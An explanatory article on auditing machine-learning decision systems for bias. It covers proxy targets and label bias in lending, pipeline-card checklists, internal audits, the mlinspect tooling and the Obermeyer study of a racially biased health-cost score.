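# Auditing machine-learning decision systems for bias in their target variables, features and training data

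## How a prediction system comes to discriminate

Banks, employers, hospitals and government agencies use machine learning to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, extra care or a visit from an investigator. A computer program finds patterns in past records that went along with some outcome, then uses them to estimate how likely that outcome is for each new person. The organisation acts on the estimate. Sometimes the decisions are systematically worse for people of one race, sex or age. These are *protected attributes*, characteristics on which the law restricts unequal treatment. The cause of the disparity can lie anywhere in the *pipeline*, the sequence of choices behind the system, from framing the problem to using the output. Auditors try to establish whether a disparity exists and, if they get enough access, which of those choices produced it.

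In 1996, as Abeba Birhane recounts in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS), Friedman and Nissenbaum divided bias in computer systems into pre-existing bias (rooted in social institutions), technical bias (from technical constraints) and emergent bias (from the context of use). Barocas and Selbst (2014) examined the separate steps of building a model in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, which the California Law Review published in 2016. They traced unintended discrimination to the definition of the target variable and its class labels, the training data, the selection of features and proxies. They also described masking, in which someone discriminates on purpose and uses the model to hide it.

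### From creditworthiness to a cut-off

The lender wants to know which borrowers are creditworthy. Creditworthiness is therefore its *ideal target*, but its database doesn't record it. *Bias in Machine Learning* (Hellström, Dignum and Bensch, 2020) gives creditworthiness as an example of a concept that designers create when they choose what to predict. The database does record whether each past borrower missed a payment, so the lender uses that as its *target variable*, or *label*, the recorded quantity that the model will predict. Because the label stands in for creditworthiness, it is a *proxy target*.

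Next the lender gathers ten years of past loans as *training data*, the records from which the model learns. It picks the *features*, the information the model will use as input: income, debts, years in the current job, postcode. It deletes race and sex. Then it trains the model. In the most common version, as Hellström and colleagues describe it, training is a search for the function *f* that minimizes the sum of (*f*(*x*) − *y*)² over all past borrowers, where *x* is a borrower's features and *y* is 1 if that borrower missed a payment and 0 if not. For a new applicant, *f*(*x*) estimates the risk of a missed payment. The lender sets a cut-off at 25% and refuses everyone above it.

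That formula does not include creditworthiness. Training fits the model to *y*, whatever *y* records, so any difference between *y* and the ideal target carries over into the decisions. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) call this difference "target-construct mismatch" and count it among the recurring shortcomings of such systems.

### What can go wrong with the target

Before a model can predict missed payments, somebody has to decide how many payments count, over what period, and how late they must be. The choice matters because missed payments are unevenly spread across groups. Emmons and Ricketts (2016), writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, counted a family as seriously delinquent if it had missed at least two monthly payments in a row. By that definition, families with a Black or Hispanic head were almost twice as likely to be delinquent as white and other families, and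 families with a head under 40 were more than twice as likely as those with a head of 62 or older. A model that predicts this label well will therefore give families with a Black, Hispanic or younger head higher risk scores on average, even if the data contain no errors.

*Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) lists an uneven target as one of three ways the choice of target can produce unfairness. The target may also be harder to predict from the available features for some groups, so the model makes more errors for them. Or the records may measure the target less accurately for some groups, which is called *label bias*, an error in the target variable that differs systematically between groups. Suppose the lender's branches in some districts enter cash payments several days late, and most customers of those branches belong to one ethnic minority. The database then shows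 missed payments that never happened, and the model predicts more missed payments for those customers.

Label bias is hard to catch because the data used to test a model usually contain the same errors as the data used to train it. Developers train the model on part of their data and test how well it predicts the rest. If the same branches recorded both parts, the model can score well by predicting what the branches recorded, even where the records are wrong. Passi and Barocas conclude that when training and test data carry the same mislabelling, there is no way to know when the model is wrong. That holds for someone who has only those data, but an auditor who also had the customers' own receipts could check the records against them.

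During six months inside an American company, Passi and Barocas followed a project that shows how far a target can drift. A subsidiary, which they call CarCorp, sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan, and it wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads. Staff first equated quality with whether a given dealer would finance the person. Few dealers shared their decisions, so the team turned to credit scores, which it had for only about a tenth of the leads and mostly as ranges. Market research suggested that a score over 500 greatly raised the chance of approval, and the goal became to sort people into two classes, above 500 and below. (Categories like these are the "class labels" in Barocas and Selbst's list.) Many people fell in a range from 476 to 525, which included scores on both sides of the cutoff, and for them the models did at best slightly better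 than a coin flip. The company halted the project. Passi and Barocas call the result a "chain of proxies". Each proxy had a practical reason, and nobody deliberately chose between a fair target and an unfair one.

### What can go wrong with the training data

If the lender had used its loan officers' past approvals as the label, the model would have learned to imitate the officers, including their prejudices. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015), prepared for the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, gives the example of an employer who has consistently rejected graduates of women's or historically black colleges. A model trained on those rejections would also give lower scores to later applicants from those colleges.

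Repayment records describe what borrowers did, but the lender has them only for people it approved. This problem is called *selective labels*, where outcomes are known only for people selected by an earlier decision. If the officers turned away most applicants from one neighbourhood, the lender has little data on how its residents repay. Past rejections can also leave a group with a smaller share of the training data than of future applicants, which is called *under-representation*. Its members then contribute little to the sum that training minimises. If different traits predict reliable repayment in that group (for example, large savings despite irregular income), the model will mostly reflect the majority's pattern.

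*Big Data, Data Science, and Civil Rights* (Barocas, Bradley and colleagues, 2017) points out that testing a model on set-aside data from the same sample cannot reveal that the sample was skewed. It adds that even a perfectly representative sample may serve a minority worse, because it contains fewer examples of the minority's behaviour. Some systems also act on a favourable prediction only when the model's certainty passes a cut-off. Hellström and colleagues point out that less data normally means more uncertainty, so a person from a small group can be denied a loan even when the model predicts "approve".

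An auditor needs a record of the data's *provenance* to judge any of this, meaning where the data came from, and who collected them, how and why. Some of CarCorp's credit scores came from applicants' own reports to affiliated firms, and others from outside lending agencies. The suppliers set their score ranges differently, and one of the company's analysts doubted the figures.

### Features, and the two meanings of "proxy"

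The lender deleted race and sex from its data, which guarantees only that two otherwise identical applicants will get the same score. Other features can still carry the deleted information. For example, a postcode can indicate race. A feature that carries such information is called a *proxy feature*.

The literature uses "proxy" for both targets and features. A proxy target is an outcome the model predicts in place of what the lender wants to know, such as "missed a payment" for creditworthiness, and the remedy is a better label. A proxy feature is an input that reveals something the lender is not supposed to use, such as postcode for race. Removing postcode from the inputs does not correct a target that counts payments as missed because a branch recorded them late.

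Ordinary loan data can reveal protected attributes. In *The Input Fallacy*, Gillis (2022) took mortgage applications that the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston had collected and tried to predict two such attributes from the remaining information. Her predictions reached an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.84 for whether an applicant was older than the local median and 0.90 for marital status. AUC is the chance that a prediction ranks a random member of the group above a random non-member, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The data were mostly traditional loan-file variables and included no shopping or browsing data.

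Deleting the proxies as well helps less than one would expect, because variables that are each weakly related to race can together predict it fairly well. Gillis built a hypothetical lender on the same applications, with simulated defaults, and removed race and the ten variables most correlated with it. The gap in median predicted risk between white and non-white borrowers shrank but persisted. She attributes part of the reduction to the model having less information to distinguish between borrowers in general.

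Excluding race from a model can even widen the gap in predicted risk between groups. In another of Gillis's simulations, ability is equally common in both groups and makes default less likely, but the lender sees only whether someone attended college, and colleges discriminate against minority applicants. A model without race has to give college attendance the same weight for everyone, so it overestimates the risk of minority borrowers. A model that includes race can weight attendance differently for each group, which brings the predicted risks closer together. Gillis does not claim that this generalises. Including a protected attribute that is itself related to default will probably increase the disparity, and it is doubtful whether a lender may lawfully include one at all.

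There is also no agreement on what makes a feature a proxy. Some proposals would ban any feature highly correlated with a protected attribute, which would rule out most of the features lenders use. Others would ban only features that carry no further information about the outcome, but Gillis replies that even postcodes probably carry some, for instance about local house prices. Barocas and Selbst told the commission about Evolv, a firm that predicted how soon employees would quit. Distance from home to work was among its best predictors. Evolv dropped it, knowing that residential segregation ties distance to race, but other companies kept using it. Barocas and Selbst saw no obvious way to decide how strong such a correlation must be to cause concern, or how useful a feature must be to justify its use despite the correlation.

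Barocas and Selbst distinguish discrimination through proxies from discrimination through feature selection, which happens when the features lack detail. An employer who judges applicants by their university's reputation will overlook capable people who went elsewhere, and members of some protected groups attend reputable universities at lower rates. More detailed features would identify these applicants, but the employer may not want to pay for them. This model is not accurate enough, whereas a model that discriminates through proxies is, in their phrase, "too good", because it detects a real inequality and bases decisions on it. They thought the law was better equipped to deal with the inaccurate model than the accurate one.

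A prejudiced lender could mask discrimination by searching for an innocent-looking feature that tracks race and deliberately relying on it. Barocas and Selbst considered this feasible but a lesser concern, since intentional discrimination in employment is already hard to prove even when employers don't go to the expense of disguising it this way.

### Two measures that can disagree

Auditors who have only the results need to summarise them. The *selection-rate ratio* is one group's selection rate divided by that of a reference group, so 1 means equal rates. *Calibration across groups* means that people with the same score have the same average outcome whatever their group. Suppose, using made-up numbers throughout, that the lender tests its model by giving loans to 200 applicants regardless of score and waiting a year.

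| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Applicants with a predicted risk of 10% | 80 | 40 |
| Of these, recorded as missing a payment | 8 (10%) | 4 (10%) |
| Applicants with a predicted risk of 40% | 20 | 60 |
| Of these, recorded as missing a payment | 8 (40%) | 24 (40%) |
| Share the lender would approve at its 25% cut-off | 80% | 40% |

With group A as the reference, the selection-rate ratio is 40% divided by 80%, or 0.5. Group B gets loans at half the rate of group A, which looks bad. Yet the scores are perfectly calibrated. In both groups, a score of 10% corresponds to an actual rate of 10%, and a score of 40% to an actual rate of 40%. The lender will cite calibration and its critics will cite the ratio, and both will be correct about the figures.

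Among applicants who paid on time, the cut-off would also have shut out 12 of 84 in group A and 36 of 72 in group B. A better formula generally cannot close all such gaps at once. Barocas and colleagues cite proofs that several intuitive measures of fairness cannot all be equal across groups when their underlying rates differ, as they do here, at 16% and 28%.

If 12 of the 24 missed payments among group B's 60 high scorers are bookkeeping errors from branches that enter cash payments late, only 12 of the 60 actually missed a payment. That is 20%, which is below the lender's cut-off, so the lender would have accepted all 60 if the score had been accurate. The table doesn't show this problem because calibration compares the score with the recorded label, which is wrong for 12 of these people.

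### Auditing the outcomes and auditing the build

An audit of outcomes compares what happens to different groups. An auditor needs the decisions and each person's group to calculate the selection-rate ratio, but many organisations do not record group membership. Checking calibration also requires the scores and what happened afterwards, which normally come from the organisation itself.

Outsiders without such data can send in test cases. The textbook chapter *Testing discrimination in practice* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan) describes a study in which Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés that differed only in the name. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. The method suits human recruiters, who can see a name and react to it. It would find nothing at the invented lender, because a model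 that never receives race gives identical scores to two applications that differ only in race, however much the postcode reveals about race. The chapter warns against treating a passed test as proof of fairness.

A failed test is also ambiguous. Barocas and colleagues observe that if white applicants receive job offers at a rate 20% higher than black applicants, the assessment may be biased, or the qualities the employer legitimately wants may be unevenly distributed. They find it extremely difficult to tell which without access to the model or the training data and an understanding of how those data arose. This difficulty matters in US law, where a neutral rule has a *disparate impact* if it burdens a protected group without sufficient justification. A claimant who shows the burden must still be ready to answer the employer's justification with a *less discriminatory alternative*, another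 model that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller disparity.

To audit how a system was built, an auditor needs to know why the developers chose the label, who recorded it, which loans are missing from the data, which features the developers used and which alternatives they tried. This requires access to the training data, records of where the data came from, the documentation and usually the people who built the system. To search for a less discriminatory alternative, the auditor must also be able to train other models. Passi and Barocas could reconstruct CarCorp's chain of proxies, which a spreadsheet of scores would not have shown, because one of them worked there as a data scientist and carried out more than 50 interviews.

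Gillis nevertheless favours testing outcomes. She thinks regulators commit a fallacy when they scrutinise inputs, because removing suspect features guarantees so little. *Big Data and Discrimination*, which she wrote with Jann Spiess, argues that machine learning makes the process behind a price harder to examine but the prices easier to test, since a regulator can run an automated rule before it is used on any customer. Her simulations are strong evidence against audits that only strike features off a list. They don't weaken the case for examining the target, because her hypothetical lender predicts default and takes the record of default as given. A regulator who ran the invented lender's model on a thousand test applicants would still not learn that the branches record cash payments late.

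## Pipeline cards and other question lists for the whole development process

The invented lender could have discovered its bookkeeping problem before training a model if someone had asked how each branch records cash payments. In *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*, Black, Naidu and colleagues (2023) compiled questions like this for every stage of development and called the result *pipeline cards*. Developers write down their answers, and a companion wiki lists published methods for finding and fixing problems.

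A team building a new system can go through the questions in order and avoid choices that are likely to cause a disparity. A team whose model already shows a disparity can work backwards by guessing which choice caused it, changing that choice, retraining the model and measuring again. Black and colleagues contrast this with the audit of the lender Upstart, in which investigators looked for a fairer model by varying only the features.

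### The seven stages

In the first stage, *viability assessment*, developers consider whether to use machine learning at all. They state the project's goals, the tensions between them, the alternatives to a model, and the evidence that the organisation can build and maintain one. Suppose the lender wants both fewer defaults and more customers in poor districts. "We have ten years of data" would be a bad answer, because it leaves open which goal comes first and whether hiring more loan officers would serve both better.

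The most searching questions concern *problem formulation*. Black and colleagues ask what number the model will predict, how that number relates to the goal, and why the team preferred it to the alternatives. They suggest comparing a proxy target with ground truth where any exists, and checking whether several candidate proxies agree with each other. They also ask whether the proxy is equally close to the goal for everyone the system will cover. The lender's label could match ground truth for most customers and still fail this last test, because the lender's records are wrong for those who pay cash at certain branches. The team must also decide whom to make predictions about. A school that wants to prevent dropouts could assess pupils in 10th or 11th grade, but by 11th grade some of the pupils it wanted to help will have left.

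In *data collection*, the main concern is who is missing. Organisations often have to link two databases, such as loan applications and repayments. A program that matches people by surname can lose women who changed theirs on marriage, and Hispanic customers whose two-part surnames the databases store differently. A loading step that drops records with "special characters" can delete everyone whose name has an accent or a tilde. These losses can be large for one group even when the overall match rate is high. If 1,000 of 10,000 customers have an accented name, and the program loses 200 of them and nobody else, a developer can truthfully report that 98% of the records matched, even though a fifth of the customers with accented names are missing.

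*Preprocessing* means cleaning the data and turning them into features. Many teams drop incomplete rows, which is a poor choice if they haven't checked whose rows those are. Filling the gaps with estimates can also affect groups differently. Black and colleagues cite work by Jeanselme and others on medical data, in which different ways of filling them gave very similar overall performance but different accuracy gaps between groups. A feature can also be less meaningful for some people than for others. For instance, distance from home is a poor measure for someone who moves often and whose recorded address is out of date.

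During *statistical modelling*, the team chooses a type of model and the formula that training will minimise. Black and colleagues ask how well that formula reflects the project's goals and whether it neglects small groups. For example, *differentially private* training protects privacy by limiting how much any one person's record can influence the model, but this also makes it harder for the model to learn about a group with few records. A developer who chose a model only by its average error would not notice this problem. Adjusting the settings that control training can sometimes make models fairer without reducing accuracy, as two of the studies that Black and colleagues cite found.

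The questions on *testing and validation* cover which measures the team will use to choose between candidate models, whether fairness is among them (if only as a tie-breaker), and whether the test data come from the population the system will serve. A credit model that works on American data may not work in Britain. Black and colleagues also ask whether the team will test the whole decision process, including the staff who act on the scores. Reporting 90% accuracy on held-out data does not answer any of these questions or rule out label bias.

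Finally, *deployment and monitoring* covers what people do with the predictions. A fair score can still lead to an unfair service if the agency makes its follow-up calls only in English, or offers pupils an after-school programme that those with family obligations can't attend. The team should know what would trigger a warning or a shutdown, and how someone can challenge a decision. The evidence is mixed on whether it helps to have a human make the final decision. Green and Chen found that online workers who saw a model's predictions made less accurate decisions than the model alone, and showed racial bias in how they responded to it. But Black and colleagues cite studies of child-welfare screening in which call workers reduced the gap between Black and white children.

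### A survey and a classroom

Black and colleagues looked for research that could help developers with such questions. They searched eight conferences on machine learning, fairness and human-computer interaction over about five years, up to 2022, and added widely cited papers from elsewhere. Of the roughly 1,000 papers they screened, about 300 dealt with a concrete source of unfairness at a particular stage of the pipeline. Most of the work was on the modelling stage, especially on ways to correct a model's behaviour. Viability, problem formulation and deployment had received much less attention.

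Only 17% of the 300 papers offered a way to measure in advance whether a choice would lead to unfairness. Black and colleagues counted 67 papers on measurement and excluded 15 that only introduced new fairness metrics, which left 52. A developer filling in the cards may suspect that dropping incomplete rows will hurt some group but have no established method for finding out how much, short of building the model both with and without those rows.

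They also had evidence that people find this kind of diagnosis hard. It came from a graduate course on the ethics of machine learning, with 37 students who had all taken at least one machine-learning course before. The students heard a 45-minute lecture on the pipeline, with several examples of harmful choices at each stage. Small teams then picked a field, such as lending or child welfare, and had 30 minutes to name a prediction task, a harm, its likely sources and possible remedies.

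Many had trouble with the first step. The finance team said its model would assess creditworthiness, but not which recorded quantity it would predict. Some of the students working on organ transplants wanted to predict who *should* receive an organ, and others who *would*. The links they drew between harms and causes were weak too. The child-welfare team attributed harm to Black communities to the tool's having only three racial categories (White, Black and Other), although Black and colleagues could see no plausible way for that to produce the disparity. The finance team blamed the "biases of developers". Several teams blamed "biased data" and proposed collecting more comprehensive data, a proposal too vague to act on.

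The students had all chosen the course, so they were probably more interested in the subject than most developers. The result is therefore a fairly strong sign that a lecture is not enough. It isn't evidence that pipeline cards work, because the exercise did not compare students with and without the cards. Black and colleagues were still testing the cards with students and practitioners when they published them.

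### Naming the cause to find the remedy

Suresh and Guttag (2021) wanted to replace the phrase "biased data." Their paper, *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle*, divides the ways a system can cause harm into seven categories.

| Source of harm | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | The data are accurate, but the world they describe leads to a harmful model | Software that learns word meanings from news and web pages associates "nurse" with women |
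| Representation bias | The training data contain too little about some of the people concerned | About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard image collection, come from the United States and 1% from China |
| Measurement bias | A label or feature is a poor proxy, or is less accurate for some groups | A firm monitors one factory more closely and so records more mistakes there |
| Aggregation bias | One model covers groups for whom the same feature means different things | General software reads a local rapper's lyrics as aggression in tweets by young people in Chicago |
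| Learning bias | The way the model is trained widens a gap | Developers shrink a model to save space, and it keeps mostly what it learned about common cases |
| Evaluation bias | The test data do not represent the people the system will serve | Dark-skinned women make up 7.4% and 4.4% of two common test sets of faces |
| Deployment bias | People use the model for something other than its purpose | Courts use a score for the risk of reoffending to decide the length of a sentence |

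Representation bias results from under-representation, while measurement bias covers both poor proxy targets and label bias. The type of bias determines which remedy can work. Suresh and Guttag imagine a researcher whose model misses heart attacks in women because it was trained on few examples. Adding more women's records improves the model. Her colleague predicts which job applicants are suitable, using ratings that people gave earlier applicants, and his model scores women lower. Adding more women's records doesn't improve his model, because the ratings themselves are biased.

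They explain the difference by treating the pipeline as a series of functions. *Y* is the ideal target and *Y′* is the recorded label. A sampling function *s* determines which people enter the data, and a measurement function *t* turns each person's *Y* into *Y′*. The first researcher's problem was in *s*, and collecting more records changed *s*. The second researcher's problem was in *t*, and adding more women did not change *t*, so their ratings had the same problem. An auditor who hears that a team has "improved the data" should therefore ask whether the team changed the sample or the measurement.

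Suresh and Guttag wrote for developers, but also for regulators and affected people, whom they expected to use the categories to question existing systems. They gave no checklist of remedies because they did not want to imply that a complete or general set of solutions exists. The pipeline cards are more concrete, and a developer is more likely to think of accented names after reading about them than after reading "representation bias". But none of the cards' questions is devoted to historical bias, so a team could answer them all well and still build an accurate model of an unjust situation.

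### Giving the questions to someone other than the developers

Developers who fill in a pipeline card are judging their own work. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), most of whom worked at Google, proposed that a separate team inside the same organisation examine the product instead, during development and before launch. Their procedure, SMACTR, is named after its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection (VentureBeat, *Google researchers release audit framework to close AI accountability gap*).

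According to lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh, auditors use the scoping stage to clarify the aim of the audit, review why the organisation wants the system and what effect it should have, and confirm the principles meant to guide the product. In the later stages, they work out whose perspectives the project includes, gather its documents, test the system and decide what to do about the results. Each stage produces documents that together form the audit report, and the organisation may decide to abandon the product as a result. Raji and colleagues warn that the work is "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical".

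In a SMACTR audit, the auditors judge the product against the company's own declared principles, so vague principles will produce a vague audit. Black and colleagues instead ask every team the same specific questions, whatever principles its company has declared.

Raji and colleagues argue for internal audits because insiders have more access. Outside auditors usually arrive after a system has begun to affect people, and they can usually see only the model's outputs because companies often protect training data and intermediate models as trade secrets. Insiders can examine more of the system, and can do so earlier. But they are employees, and Raji and colleagues concede that credible outside experts are less influenced by considerations inside the organisation. They present internal audits as a complement to external ones, partly because internal audits produce documents that outsiders could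 later inspect. Outsiders will see those documents only if the company shares them or a law compels disclosure.

Raji and colleagues borrowed much of this from aviation and medicine, where checklists have a good record, but they were cautious because someone can apply a checklist blindly and miss how the problems interact. They recommend avoiding yes/no questions and asking engineers to describe how they assessed a risk. Several questions on the pipeline cards don't follow this advice. For example, "Will my system be monitored?" can be answered in one word, although the follow-up questions about what would trigger a shutdown need a fuller answer.

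### Checking group shares in the code

Software can answer some of the questions about preprocessing. In *Lightweight Inspection of Data Preprocessing in Native Machine Learning Pipelines*, Grafberger, Stoyanovich and Schelter introduced mlinspect, a free software library that examines the Python code data scientists use to prepare training data. It first turns the code into a diagram of steps, such as joining two tables, selecting rows or filling in missing values. It then runs the code once and records the make-up of the data before and after each step. If a group's share of the data changes by more than the user's threshold, mlinspect marks the step and shows the line of code responsible.

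Grafberger, Guha and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *mlinspect* with a table of four people, two aged 60 and two aged 20. One line of code keeps only those who live in postcode 123. Both older people live there, but only one of the younger ones does. This leaves three rows and changes the split between old and young from 50/50 to about 67/33, even though the code doesn't filter on age.

This works even when the data no longer contain the protected attribute. In the main example, a hospital predicts which patients are at risk of serious complications and has a legal duty to serve all ages and races equally well. The code deletes the age column early on, so a data scientist could not tell from the finished training data whether a later step had removed too many older patients. The program tracks which original row each processed row came from, so it can still count them by age. The same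 hospital code fills in missing values for race with the most common one, which may record minority patients as belonging to the majority.

The threshold needs care, because checking one step at a time can miss a change that builds up over several steps. Suppose the lender starts with 500 men and 500 women, and its code links three further databases by surname, losing 1% of the men and 10% of the women each time. The first link leaves 495 men and 450 women, so the women's share falls from 50% to 47.6%. The second and third links each lower the share by about the same amount, so a threshold of five percentage points never triggers a warning. At the end, 485 men and about 365 women remain, and the women's share is 42.9%. Grafberger (2024), in *Instrumentation and Analysis of Native ML Pipelines via Logical Query Plans*, lists checking one step at a time among mlinspect's limitations and wants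 future tools to detect problems that span several steps.

A change in shares is also only a hint, since it may not affect the predictions. A second library from the same project, mlwhatif, tests for such effects by creating several versions of the code (for instance, with different row filters), running them all and comparing the resulting models on accuracy or a measure of fairness. Black and colleagues reported finding no tool in their survey for tracing how preprocessing choices affect fairness. These two libraries do part of that job, but they appeared at database conferences, which were not among the eight conferences that the survey searched systematically.

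Neither tool can check whether the label is right. The hospital code marks patients as high-risk if they had more than 1.2 times the average number of complications for their age group. If patients over 60 average five complications and patients under 30 average one, a 65-year-old with five counts as low-risk and a 25-year-old with two counts as high-risk, which may or may not be what the hospital wants. Grafberger, Stoyanovich and Schelter list six potential problems in this code but do not include the definition of the label.

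### Do checklists change what developers build?

Many studies examine how companies use such lists, but very few measure the lists' effect. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners that appeared between 2019 and August 2025. Interviews were the main method in 106 of them, and only two ran controlled experiments.

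The interviews suggest that companies use checklists more than they used to. Early studies rarely found fairness checklists in daily use. By 2024, Madaio and colleagues had observed data scientists and product managers rewriting the items and building them into their own tools and routines. Deng and colleagues also found recent reports of teams considering bias while still formulating the problem, which Passi and Barocas had not seen at CarCorp. These findings show that people use the lists and think about the questions. To find out whether the lists lead to fairer models, a researcher would have to give the same task to teams with and without a checklist and compare their models.

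The effect may not be large. Practitioners in several studies feared that their work was turning into box-ticking, usually because they lacked time and staff. In interviews for *Towards a Non-Ideal Methodological Framework for Responsible ML* (2024), seven participants said that practitioners often have no incentive to discuss checklist questions seriously. One, a health researcher, thought the questions were good but would not make anyone examine their own design critically. Tools can also give practitioners false confidence. Deng and colleagues describe practitioners who ran every fairness metric in a software package without understanding them, then used the ones they had picked to justify the model.

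Existing tools are also poorly suited to finding the problems that pipeline cards are meant to catch. According to Deng and colleagues, they mostly evaluate a model's outputs and offer little support for problem formulation, labelling or feature design. Black and colleagues had found much the same gap in the research literature three years earlier.

Many developers do not evaluate outputs by group. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025) reports interviews with 26 practitioners. Twelve evaluated fairness little or not at all, eleven relied on ordinary performance measures instead, and three used explicit fairness metrics. When fairness competed with performance, usability or deadlines, 16 of the 26 left it out of the decision. The sample is small, but a checklist for teams like these would probably make little difference unless a manager or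 regulator required them to use it.

### When one repair spoils another

A list of questions also encourages developers to fix problems one by one, and Black and colleagues doubt that this is safe. Most papers in their survey address a single source of bias and implicitly assume it is the only one. They cite an exception by Li and colleagues, who found that a method of correcting an unrepresentative sample by choosing additional records can make a model more unfair if the labels are also biased.

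For example, suppose the customers of the lender's cash-paying branches really miss payments 20% of the time, but late bookkeeping makes the recorded figure 40%. The lender has few of their records, so its model mostly applies the majority's pattern to them and predicts a risk of about 20%, which happens to be right. A developer then notices the under-representation and collects thousands more records from the same branches. With enough data, the model learns the false figure and predicts a risk of 40%, so the lender's 25% cut-off excludes people it previously accepted. The developer was right that these customers were under-represented, but collected more data before anyone had checked the label.

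Similarly, Black and colleagues cite evidence that forcing a model to satisfy a fairness metric at the modelling stage can make it less fair by that same metric when the labels are biased. Both results suggest examining the target first, but two findings are not enough to establish a general order of repairs. Black and colleagues call for more research on such interactions and for tools to help developers explore them.

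Black and colleagues also admit that a team can nearly always make a model fairer with enough effort, but hardly ever perfectly fair, and that developers have little guidance on how to choose between imperfect options. The lender, for example, could count payments as missed only once they are 60 days late. Cash payments that a branch enters a few days late would then no longer be recorded as missed. But far fewer borrowers would have a missed payment on record, so the model would have fewer examples to learn from, and its predictions would be least reliable for the smallest groups. A completed pipeline card would describe both options but would not show which is better. Black and colleagues want machine-learning specialists and ethicists to develop guidelines for such choices together, and they recommend research on how developers currently trade one kind of bias against another.

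## The health-cost score and the test for a wrong target variable

An auditor can test whether a label is a good stand-in for the ideal target by comparing the model's scores with a measure closer to that target. American hospitals chose patients for extra care using a commercial score that predicted how much each patient would cost. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues showed in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

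### The programme and the data

The extra care came from "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses a team of dedicated nurses and more appointments with their primary care doctor. The programmes are expensive, so places are limited. Health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, so they only have to predict needs. To predict the benefit itself, they would have to estimate how each patient would fare with and without the programme. By industry estimates, tools of this kind covered about 200 million people a year in the United States.

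Obermeyer and colleagues studied one large academic hospital, which received a score for every patient in each enrolment period. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile were automatically identified for the programme. For those above the 55th percentile, the hospital sent their doctors background information and asked the doctors to consider enrolling them.

The sample included 6,079 insured patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white, between 2013 and 2015. For each patient, the researchers had the model's inputs, its score, and the diagnoses, laboratory results and bills from the following year. They also knew what the developer had trained the model to predict. Outside researchers rarely get all of this for a commercial system. The researchers in this study had no contact with the developer until they had finished the analysis.

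The inputs came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs. The developer had left out race. The label was the patient's total medical spending in the year ahead.

### One test, two outcomes

Let *R* be the score, *Y* an outcome, and *W* and *B* the white and Black patients. The score is unbiased with respect to *Y* if, at every value of *R*,

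E[*Y* | *R*, *W*] = E[*Y* | *R*, *B*]

This is calibration across groups, meaning that people with the same score have the same average *Y* whichever group they belong to. The result depends on which variable the auditor uses for *Y*. Developers normally use the label. Obermeyer and colleagues used the label and then repeated the test with measures of health, which were closer to the ideal target.

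| Outcome (*Y*) | Patients compared | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical costs in the following year | At the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Medical costs in the following year | In the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions | At the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The score roughly passes the test for costs, because Black and white patients had similar costs at every level of the score. It fails for health, because Black patients at the cut-off for automatic enrolment had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients at the same cut-off. Black patients also had worse laboratory results and vital signs at a given score, with higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function, more severe anaemia and higher cholesterol. Using earlier clinical research, Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that the difference in blood sugar control alone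 implied a 30% difference in mortality.

The score can pass one test and fail the other because Black patients cost less than equally sick white patients. The difference was $1,801 a year between patients with the same number of chronic conditions. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white patient to incur the same costs, and a model that predicted costs accurately gave the two patients the same score. Black patients' care also involved less spending on surgery and specialists and more on emergency visits and dialysis.

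Insurance cannot explain the gap, since everyone in the sample had it. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients have more trouble getting to a doctor or taking time away from work and children, and that some doctors treat Black patients differently or have not earned their trust. They cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more preventive care than those assigned to a white doctor.

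A developer who checked only predictive accuracy would have had no reason to worry. The Society of Actuaries had compared the accuracy of ten of the most widely used algorithms of this kind, including this one, by measuring how well they predicted costs.

### What a better label would change

The study's most quoted result is that the Black share of automatically identified patients would rise from 17.7% to 46.5% without the bias. The 46.5% figure came from a simulation in which the researchers compared a white patient above the 97th percentile with a Black patient below it, and swapped the two if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally healthy.

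Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, attribute the increase to replacing cost with a closer measure of need, but the simulation did not train a model on a new label. It also used the conditions patients had in the year the score was meant to predict, data that no model could have had in advance.

To test the effect of changing the label, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models of their own on two thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The models used the same kind of inputs, excluding race, and differed only in the label. One predicted total costs, another predicted "avoidable" costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

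| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The Black share almost doubled between the first row and the last, which is a large effect but much smaller than the simulated one. The right baseline is 14.1% rather than the commercial model's 17.7%, because that model was trained on a national dataset and the new ones were trained on this hospital's patients.

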